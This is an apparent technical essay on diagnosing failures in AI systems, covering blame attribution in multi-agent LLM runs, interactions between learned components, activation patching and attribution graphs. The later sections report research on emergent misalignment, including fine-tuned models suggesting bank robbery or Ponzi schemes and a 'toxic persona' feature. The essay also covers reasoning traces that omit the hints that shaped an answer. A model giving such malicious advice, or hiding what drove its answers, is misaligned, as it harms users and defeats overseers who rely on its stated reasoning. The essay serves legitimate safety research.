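| | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
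| Best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods, GPT-4o | 54.3% | 25.5% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Prompting, newer models | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

Models can now clearly do better than chance, but they still miss the labelled step in about half the short runs and most of the long ones. Some of these figures are also uncertain. Judging by their reported percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, and 11 correct answers out of 28 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to a little over a half. Liao and colleagues' method was only about 40% accurate on short runs when they replaced GPT-4o with any of three newer open-weight models, so its prompts may be tuned to GPT-4o.

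Who&When's logs also omit what each agent received. In the shop's case, such a log would show that the researcher wrote "60 days" but not whether the page it opened listed 30 or 60. If the page listed 60, the fault would lie in the index. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed because these inputs are missing.

Their own benchmark has 220 failed runs with complete traces, including some by a single agent that repairs software. A model that could search the traces identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of the runs and the decisive step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Early mistakes were harder to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 52% when the decisive step came in the last third of the run but 8% when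 it came in the first third, probably because a bad plan can look reasonable until much later.

### Kinds of failure

Other researchers classify the agents' mistakes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. They developed it from 150 traces and applied it to more than 1,600, from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that the experts who helped develop MAST agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

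In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), repeating earlier steps accounts for 15.7% of failures, and the agent acting against its own stated reasoning accounts for 13.2%. Missing, incomplete and incorrect verification together account for 17.3%, so the lapse at step 4 of the example is a common kind.

A label like "incomplete verification" suggests what to repair, but the repair might not have changed the outcome, since the verifier may skip its checks in many successful runs too. A failure can also have several interacting causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label for each run.

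### Testing a diagnosis by replay

The definition of a decisive step refers to what would have happened after a correction, so the natural test is to make the correction and see. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated this procedure:

1. A language model divides the log into *trials*. A trial starts when the system makes a plan and lasts until it makes a new one.
2. For each trial, the model names the step and agent it suspects and gives a reason.
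3. The model turns this suspicion into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions to another agent.
4. The system goes back to its saved state just before the suspected step, applies the edit and continues from there. It does this three times for each edit.

The diagnosis is *validated* if at least two of the three runs succeed. Otherwise, another model checks whether the agents carried out the edit and how many of up to five milestones they reached on the way to the answer. If at least two runs carried out the edit and got more than 20% further than the original, the diagnosis is *partially validated*. If they carried it out but made no such progress, it is *refuted*, and in all other cases it is *inconclusive*.

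In the shop example, the edit might change step 3 to "Open the policy page and quote the line that gives the limit." If the verifier does this and the customer hears "30 days" in two of three runs, the test supports the diagnosis that nobody had checked the page.

Ma and colleagues tested 234 trials from failed web-research runs. They validated the diagnosis in 49, partially validated it in 16 and refuted it in 46. The other 123 were inconclusive. In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edit told the agent to open the file, but the agent had already done so, and the run failed again.

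Many of the inconclusive trials exposed a limitation in an agent. In one, the edited instruction was for the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDFs, the procedure solved three questions whose trials had been inconclusive.

The edited runs succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on web research and 49% of the time on mathematics problems. Two methods that let the system criticise its final answer and try to improve it fixed none of the 26 failed runs in the comparison. Correcting a run near the suspected step seems to work much better than correcting it at the end.

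Rescuing a run by editing a step doesn't prove that the step was at fault. The instruction "Tell the writer that the limit is 30 days" would rescue the shop's run from almost any point, because it supplies the answer. It would mask the researcher's error, as would a filter that rewrites every "60" as "30".

Replay also requires the harness to save the system's full state at each step, including the browser's history. Ma and colleagues could not restart runs from the published logs, so they had to collect new failures. The shop's engineers would also need a copy of the payment tool, because otherwise each replay might issue a real refund.

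### Is there a single right step?

All the accuracy figures above depend on the experts' labels being right. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and found the label doubtful in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the system had tried several plans and each had failed for a different reason. In five, two agents had gone wrong together, as when an orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist and the agent clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones.

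*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) poses a more fundamental challenge, arguing that many failures have no single right answer. Three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts often disagreed about how the task should have gone. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

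The researchers therefore ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, and had each model produce its own ranking by diagnosing every run three times. They scored each model's ranking from 0 to 1, giving the most credit for putting widely marked steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining models from different companies usually raised the score further, probably because they detect different things.

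In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look incapable by accepting only one answer. This probably explains part of the low scores, since a model that attributed the failure in the shop's run to the verifier would score zero under the earliest-error rule. But their ranking score can't be compared with the older accuracy figures, and newer models also do much better on the old single-answer benchmark.

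The 56.1% figure may also exaggerate the experts' disagreement. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert would mark many steps that a lenient one didn't, even if they agreed on the main error. When Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a clear rule and asked for one step, agreement before any discussion was moderate to good (0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance). The two studies used different runs and measures, but a clear rule probably removes some of the disagreement. It does this by fixing in advance whether to blame the researcher or the verifier, and another team could reasonably choose the other way.

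*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges can also disagree about the detailed cause of a failure, even when they receive identical inputs. A short list of possible causes is probably more useful to an engineer than a single diagnosis, because the engineer can test each one by replaying the run.

### Does the model know more than it says?

Small models may do poorly because they can't recognise the decisive step, or because they recognise it but fail to report it. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues ran seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on traces from Who&When and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of every step. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, to give the labelled step the highest score.

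The probe found the labelled step more often than any prompting method in all 14 comparisons (seven models, each on short and long runs). With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best prompting method found it in 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The researchers also tried to close this gap. Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, concentrate on the labelled step. Others strongly influence the step number that the model writes. The researchers used a vote among a few heads of the first kind to choose a step, then added a signal for that step's number to heads of the second kind. This intervention, which they call *grafting*, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on short runs to 30.2%. Step accuracy was higher than with prompting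 in all 14 comparisons.

The probe doesn't show that the model knows which step was decisive. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples, whereas the prompted model had none. The probe may have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as the decisive step tending to come early or from a particular agent. A classifier given only each step's position and the agent's name would be a useful comparison. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but the researchers also used labelled examples to choose which heads should vote.

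### Replays and chance

The definition of a decisive step treats a run as if it had one fixed outcome, but sampling makes each replay different. Suppose the verifier sometimes does open the policy page, so that restarting the shop's run at step 3 without any edit gives the right answer 30% of the time. Even a useless edit would then succeed at least twice in three runs with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

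Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times to reduce the effect of chance, but they compared the results with the single original run, which they had selected because it failed. They validated 21% of their diagnoses on web research, about the share that useless edits would produce in this example. The real success rate without edits may have been much lower, especially on hard questions, but measuring it would require unedited replays from the same step.

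Engineers who want to rely on a replay should compare the success rates with and without the corrected step. To distinguish 30% from 60% with the usual error limits, they need about 40 replays with the correction and 40 without. A step is decisive if correcting it substantially raises the chance of success, and a run may have several such steps.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but an investigator can't assume that this text gives the real cause of a mistake. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are now old, and the rates may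 differ in current ones.

The mismatches between reasoning and action that MAST counts are easier to detect, because a reader can see that the agent wrote one thing and did another. In the hint experiment, the reasoning agreed with the answer but left out the hint that had influenced it, so nobody could have found the influence by reading the trace.

For this reason, an agent's input is often more useful to know than its explanation. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about Who&When, whose logs may include snippets of reasoning but omit the input the agent had when it acted. With the full input, an investigator can also test a stated reason. If the researcher at step 2 wrote "the policy page says 60 days", the engineers can rerun that step 40 times with the page in its input and 40 times without it. If "60 days" comes up equally often, the page had little effect on the answer, even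 though the researcher cited it.

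## Judging learned components that depend on one another

Replaying an agent's run can show that one component gave a bad output. But a better component might not have improved the result, because learned components adapt to one another's errors.

Suppose the shop's retriever scores each page by how likely it is to be the right one. A small learned component, the gate, uses the score to decide whether the chatbot or a member of staff answers. Pages that score 95% are right only 80% of the time, so in training the gate learned to let the chatbot answer only at 95% or above. An engineer corrects the scores, and the same pages now get 80%. The retriever has improved, but the gate's threshold is still 95%, so it sends nearly every question to staff.

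A learned component has no specification, so the components that depend on it can rely only on what it actually does, including its mistakes. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes cases from Google in which a model fits itself to the errors in its input, so that correcting the input without notice can do sudden damage. The paper sums up the wider problem as "changing anything changes everything".

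Sculley and colleagues also warn about components whose errors compensate for one another. Suppose two filters check every wrong refund, and the shop pays only if both miss it. Each misses 10%, and if their misses are independent, 1% get through. The team replaces one filter with a new model that misses 5%, but the other filter misses all of those too. Now 5% get through, although the new filter misses half as many as the old one.

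### When retraining makes no difference

The obvious repair is to retrain whatever depends on the changed component. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that this may not be enough. In their system, one model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and two others used the result to detect cars and pedestrians. A new depth model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained both detectors on its output. The table gives average precision, where higher is better, for one of the two detector designs they tried:

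| | Old depth model | New depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| The same, after training only on pedestrians within 20 metres | 30.5 | 34.2 |

The new depth model was better at short distances and worse at long ones, and most cars were far away. This explains the first row but not the drop for pedestrians, because the test counted only nearby pedestrians, whose depth estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that the distant pedestrians in the training data, whose shapes were now noisier, had also made the detector worse at recognising nearby ones. The last row supports this explanation. The repair brought this detector's score back only to 34.2, about where it started (34.4), while the other design improved from 43.0 to 46.1.

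### Repairing a captioning system by hand

Engineers normally have to build a better component to find out whether it would help. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used an easier method: they had people produce the output that a better component would give. They tried this on a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector with a 1,000-word vocabulary listed words for what was in the picture. A language model turned those words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the caption that best matched it.

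Paid online workers first judged the captions for 1,000 photographs. Other workers then corrected the output of one component by adding and removing words in the detector's list, striking out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or choosing the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had workers judge the new captions.

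| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered most, although the system's designers had expected the detector to. To repair the reranker's output, people chose the best of ten captions, but this repair has a limit, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found none of the ten good. The test also favored this repair, since people judged the results.

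Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model produced a less accurate caption about a person, because it gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list of activities also led to captions such as "a woman holding an office".

When only the activities were repaired, 57.1% of captions were satisfactory, seven fewer per thousand photographs than with no repair. That difference could be chance, but an automatic score that compares captions with human-written ones also fell, from 0.974 to 0.948. Repairing only the objects gave 69.1%, so also repairing the activities seems not to have helped.

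On average, however, the components look nearly independent. The three repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points when made separately, or 27.5 in total, and 29.1 when made together. The dependence shows up in particular photographs and kinds of repair, so a team that tracked only the overall score would miss it.

The study's multi-component captioning system is outdated, since a single network can now caption a photograph. The method still works wherever people can read and correct what one component passes to the next, and the study's full set of repairs cost at most $1,850. However, the method tests the effect of perfect components, while real improvements are partial.

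### Two changes that fail together

Suppose the shop replaces both its retriever and its language model. Engineers test all four combinations on the same questions and get these invented failure rates:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 4% | 5% |
| New retriever | 6% | 19% |

The old retriever returned one page. The new one finds the right page more often but returns five, sometimes including last year's policy. The old model answered mostly from the first page, while the new model combines everything it receives. That is harmless with one page, but with five pages the model mixes up the limits.

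Real retrievers can cause this problem. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant passages from a strong retriever mislead language models more than those from a weak one, presumably because they look more relevant. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross (2026) notes that retrievers typically rank documents one at a time, while the model answers from the whole set. A team that tests the retriever by itself can therefore miss the harm.

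With both changes, the failure rate rises by 15 points, from 4% to 19%. The new retriever alone adds 2 points and the new model alone adds 1. The other 12 are the interaction effect, which needs both changes:

19 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 12

Both changes would probably pass a review that tested them separately, as OpenAI's training changes did before its April 2025 update. Substitution tests on the failing system, however, make each change look responsible for most of the rise. Putting back the old retriever lowers the rate by 14 points, and putting back the old model lowers it by 13. These reductions add up to 27 points, although the rate rose by only 15. Releasing the changes one at a time doesn't show which is responsible either, because most of the rise appears after the second release, whichever change that is.

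### Sharing out the blame

A manager may still ask how much of the rise is due to each component. The standard answer is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. It considers every order in which the components could have changed and averages what each one adds. With two components there are two orders:

- Retriever: (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 points
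- Model: (1 + 13) / 2 = 7 points

The shares correctly add up to 15 points, but they don't show that neither change does much harm alone. The new retriever alone raises the failure rate from 4% to 6%, not to the 12% a reader would expect from "retriever, 8 points". Rolling back the retriever leaves a failure rate of 5%, not the expected 11%. Two unrelated faults that added 8 and 7 points in every combination would have the same Shapley values, although they would need two repairs and this failure needs only one.

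Dividing up the variance has a similar weakness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in agents' scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. The same calculation on the shop's four rates gives 43% to the retriever, 33% to the model and only 24% to the interaction, even though the interaction caused 12 of the 15 points. The averages for "new retriever" and "new model" both include the bad combination, so part of the interaction's effect is counted as the retriever's and part as the model's.

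A split is useful when each component needs a single number, as in training a team of agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that if every agent receives the team's score as its reward, an agent that harmed the result gets the same signal as one that helped. It instead rewards an agent by how much worse the result would be without its contribution. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values, which always add up to the team's reward. The Shapley-based method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) beat other multi-agent systems by 14% on average across four benchmarks. An approximate split may well be good enough for training, which averages over many runs, but an investigator has to explain one failure.

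Shapley values can also help rank dozens of components for closer inspection. When interactions between components are small, the values are close to the effects of changing each component separately and aren't misleading. Readers can tell whether the interactions are small only if the report includes them too.

### Interactions in systems built on language models

In recent tests, the same change often helps one model and harms another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four harnesses. On 45 programming tasks, which each pair attempted four times, two of the models had these success rates with two of the harnesses:

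| | OpenCode | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 36.1% |

A developer who had tested only DeepSeek would have chosen Codex CLI. If that developer had later switched to MiniMax, the new model would have looked disappointing.

A component can have a large effect without interacting with another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a change of harness that lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Medium by 34 points each. The new harness was worse for both models, and the size of the drop didn't depend on the model.

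The effect of a prompt or retrieved text can also depend on the model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate (answers that were right before the upgrade and wrong after it) of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that summarising the retrieved text tended to lower accuracy for three models but raised it for a fourth, from Mistral.

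*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It estimated that scores vary about five times as much with the choice of model as with the choice of harness. But its statistical model has no interaction term, so a harness that helped one model and hurt another by the same amount would appear to have no effect.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that required several lookups, an agent using the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five additions. Yet a formula that gave each addition a fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variance, and Liu concludes that engineers can assess the additions independently.

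I would not rely on that conclusion, because tool use accounts for most of the fit. Agents without it had no command for submitting an answer and nearly always failed. Among the 16 combinations with tools, fixed effects explain only about 37% of the variance in Liu's published scores, and the rest is interaction or chance. Stronger models may be less sensitive, as Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with tool use alone as with all five additions.

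### Retraining, fixing interfaces and testing combinations

Training the components together accounts for their dependence directly. This is routine within one neural network, because the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the final result. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that this calculation can't be carried through a search index or a tool call. *Optimas* (2025) gets around this by learning a separate score for each component, designed to rise when the whole system's result would improve. Engineers can then adjust one component without running the full system every time.

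Joint training also has practical obstacles. The shop can't retrain a model that belongs to a cloud provider, and Wu and colleagues note that one model may supply input to thousands of others whose requirements conflict. Joint training also makes the components more dependent on one another, so replacing one later may require retraining them all.

Fixing the interface limits how a change in one component can affect the others. The simplest way is to keep using a frozen version of a component until the team has tested the new one, though the frozen version gradually goes out of date. A stricter way is to guarantee certain properties of what passes through the interface. For example, if the retriever's scores had always matched the true probabilities, the gate would not have adapted to inflated scores. In the two-by-two example, a filter that lets only current policies through would probably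 remove most of the interaction, and the shop could keep both new components.

Prompts also need care, because they can stop working when the model changes. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio spent a couple of months adapting its prompts to a new model. Using a fixed set of tests to find the prompts that had stopped working cut this to a couple of weeks.

Testing combinations of component versions requires no retraining, but even ten components with two versions each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 6% rate takes about 1,900 requests per combination, or nearly two million in all.

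Large interactions take far fewer requests to find. Telling 4% from 19% takes about 70 requests per combination. A team could test the old system, each of the ten changes alone and all 45 pairs, for a total of 56 combinations and about 4,000 requests. At the usual 5% level, about two of the pairs would look harmful by chance, so the team should rerun any that stand out. This plan would easily catch the shop's interaction, but it misses small interactions and those that need three changes.

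For most teams, it seems best to test the pairs in each release and tighten the interface wherever an interaction appears. Joint training makes more sense when the components rarely change and one team controls all of them.

### Separate modules or one trained system

The same trade-off arises when engineers first design a system. They can build it from modules with readable outputs, or train it *end to end*, which means adjusting all of it at once to improve the final result.

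Modules make failures easier to investigate. At Tempe, the classifier passed on a label, so the NTSB could see that the software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. A network trained to turn camera images directly into steering and braking does not have to produce such a label. Modules also let engineers replace one part and check the replacement against that part's own test.

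However, each interface between modules discards information. The captioning system's language model received a list of words instead of the photograph, so its input didn't show who was wearing the glasses. Each module also has its own training objective, which may not match what the system needs, as when the depth model improved at the wrong distances. End-to-end training avoids both problems, but it leaves the parts without separate tasks on which to test them.

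Using modules may reduce performance only slightly. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports three case studies in which systems built from several components performed about as well as single large models, with up to 60% less delay and 71% lower cost. There are only three cases, and the method's designers picked them, so they can't show that this holds generally.

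Readable interfaces also don't guarantee that results from testing components separately will hold for the whole system. For that, the system must be nearly decomposable, and the captioning system was not in places, despite its division into three components. Still, a readable interface lets an investigator see what one component passed to the next, and correct it by hand to see what changes. The shop has good reason to keep readable interfaces for the policy page, the purchase date and the payment, where someone can say what the right value is, and to let the model word the reply.

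## Finding the fault inside a trained network

Nobody designed the parts of a language model, so there are no readable interfaces between them. Suppose the shop's engineers have confirmed that the current policy page reached the model, and the model still answered "60 days". To trace the fault further, they have to find the network's components before they can test them. They also need access to the network's weights and the intermediate values it computes, which most companies that rent a model from a provider don't have.

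Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then updates the lists in a series of *layers*, often several dozen. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, for example from the "30" on the policy page to the position just before the answer. Neurons then process the information at each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token.

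### Swapping activations between two runs

*Activation patching* is a test that overwrites some activations in one run of a network with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the model gets the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

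To diagnose a failure, an investigator needs a prompt that fails and a nearly identical one that passes. Suppose the shop's model answers 60 when the customer begins with "Hey" and 30 when she begins with "Hello", with the same policy page in both prompts. (These figures are invented.) The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The engineers record d, the logit of "30" minus the logit of "60", and calculate how much of the difference between the two runs a patch restores:

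share restored = (d_patched − d_failing) / (d_passing − d_failing)

If d is 3 in the passing run, −1 in the failing run and 2 in the failing run after the patch, the share is

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 75%

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) also measures the effect by the change in this logit difference. The choice of measure affects the result. If only these two answers are possible, the probability of "30" is 27% in the failing run, 88% after the patch and 95% in the passing run. Measured in probabilities, the same patch therefore restores about 90% of the gap between the two runs.

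Researchers normally repeat the patch across many layers and positions. For the shop's model, part of the result might look like this:

| Position patched | At the input | After layer 12 | After layer 24 | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 100% | 55% | 5% | 0% |
| Final token | 0% | 35% | 75% | 100% |

The setup guarantees the results in the outer columns, because replacing the greeting at the input turns the failing prompt into the passing one, and replacing the final position after the last layer replaces the answer. The inner columns are informative because they show that most of the greeting's influence has reached the final position by layer 24. The engineers could then patch the attention heads in the earlier layers one at a time to find which ones moved it.

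These patches copy from the passing run into the failing one, so they test whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the right answer depends on it. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), for example, treats a component as necessary for one reading of an idiom if intervening on it makes that reading less likely. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. If two parts of the network carry the same information, replacing only one may change nothing, just as deleting one of two wrong refund limits did not change the chatbot's answer.

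Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. If a component misreads the policy page in both runs, and the greeting in one of them happens to compensate, the engineers will trace the error to the greeting. A result from one pair of prompts identifies a cause only for that pair, so the engineers would have to repeat the test on many pairs to conclude that casual greetings cause the error in general.

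### From activations to features

The engineers might find by patching that the fault passes through the final position at layer 24, but the activation there is a list of thousands of numbers. Looking at single neurons rarely helps, because most respond to several unrelated things. This is partly due to superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has neurons. A *feature* is a direction in the network's activity that represents a property of the input or the coming output, such as "formal greeting" or "about to give a number of days".

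To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. They then label a direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. For example, a feature labeled "casual tone" may actually respond to short sentences.

The next step is to find out how the features affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original's neurons. They then drew an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to the next, up to the output token. They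 removed the nodes and arrows that contributed little and grouped features with related meanings.

The graph leaves some of the computation unexplained. The replacement model does not reproduce the original's activations exactly, so the researchers account for the difference by adding *error nodes* that nobody can interpret. They also take the original model's attention patterns as given. A graph can therefore show that information came from a particular token, but not why a head attended to that token.

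For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin". It also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a shortcut as well. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model with an ablation and a substitution, each applied to groups of features. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

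### Why Claude named a paper its supposed author did not write

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to explain hallucinations, in which a model makes up false information. A model that has only learned to continue text will normally guess. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat, it continued with "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. In a chat, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

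The attribution graph suggests that declining is the default. Features that are active in any chat with the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. A group of "unknown name" features, which are active by default when a name appears, strengthens them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

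This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. They seem to have suppressed the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title.

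The researchers tested this account by changing the strength of the "known answer" features:

| Question | Original reply | Change to the features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | An apology | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Suppressed | Sometimes a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Underspecified" |
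| Name a paper by Josh Batson | An apology | Strengthened | A made-up answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Suppressed | Eventually, a refusal |

The questions about Karpathy and Batson (one of the study's authors) are almost identical, and changing the same features turned each kind of reply into the other. This is good evidence that the features helped cause the hallucination on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show how many of the model's hallucinations arise this way. A wider role is more plausible because an earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma models and showed that they affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

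Other tests fit the account less well. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. In general, the researchers had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting results, and changes that large may have effects that never occur in ordinary use. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

If this account is right, the fault lies in how the features are connected, and no component has failed the way the crashed copying job did. The name features respond to a familiar name, and the "can't answer" features make the model decline unless something suppresses them. The problem is that a familiar name suppresses them even when the model lacks the fact needed to answer. Strengthening the "can't answer" features everywhere would be a poor repair, because the model would probably also decline many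 questions it can answer, including the one about Jordan. It would be better to make the suppression depend on whether the model has the particular fact.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The prompts were not a random sample of failures, so an engineer can't assume that the method will explain one failure in four. When the method works, a trained reader usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though the follow-up tests can take longer. A graph that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence of safety, since the researchers say there is a significant chance that their method would have missed the problem.

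### A feature behind emergent misalignment

Lindsey and colleagues started from individual answers, whereas OpenAI researchers have used features to investigate a change in a model's behaviour across many questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset, in this case code with security holes. The model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. This is puzzling because a programmer would describe the training data as insecure code, which does not explain malicious answers on other subjects.

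Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then tested each model on 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the models trained on incorrect answers gave such responses, and they did so whatever the field. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

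To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts, in the original model and in the fine-tuned ones.
3. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and *steered* the original model with each, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token.
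4. They kept the ten features that caused the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features responds most to speech by morally questionable characters in the training text, and also to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Most of the other nine concern sarcasm or fiction.

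These results suggest how the fault could spread. During its original training, a model has to imitate many kinds of people, including cruel and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards anything that makes bad advice more likely, including activating such a persona, but the persona also affects how the model responds to other questions. Some evidence for this comes from written reasoning rather than from features. When the team rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT" in its written reasoning.

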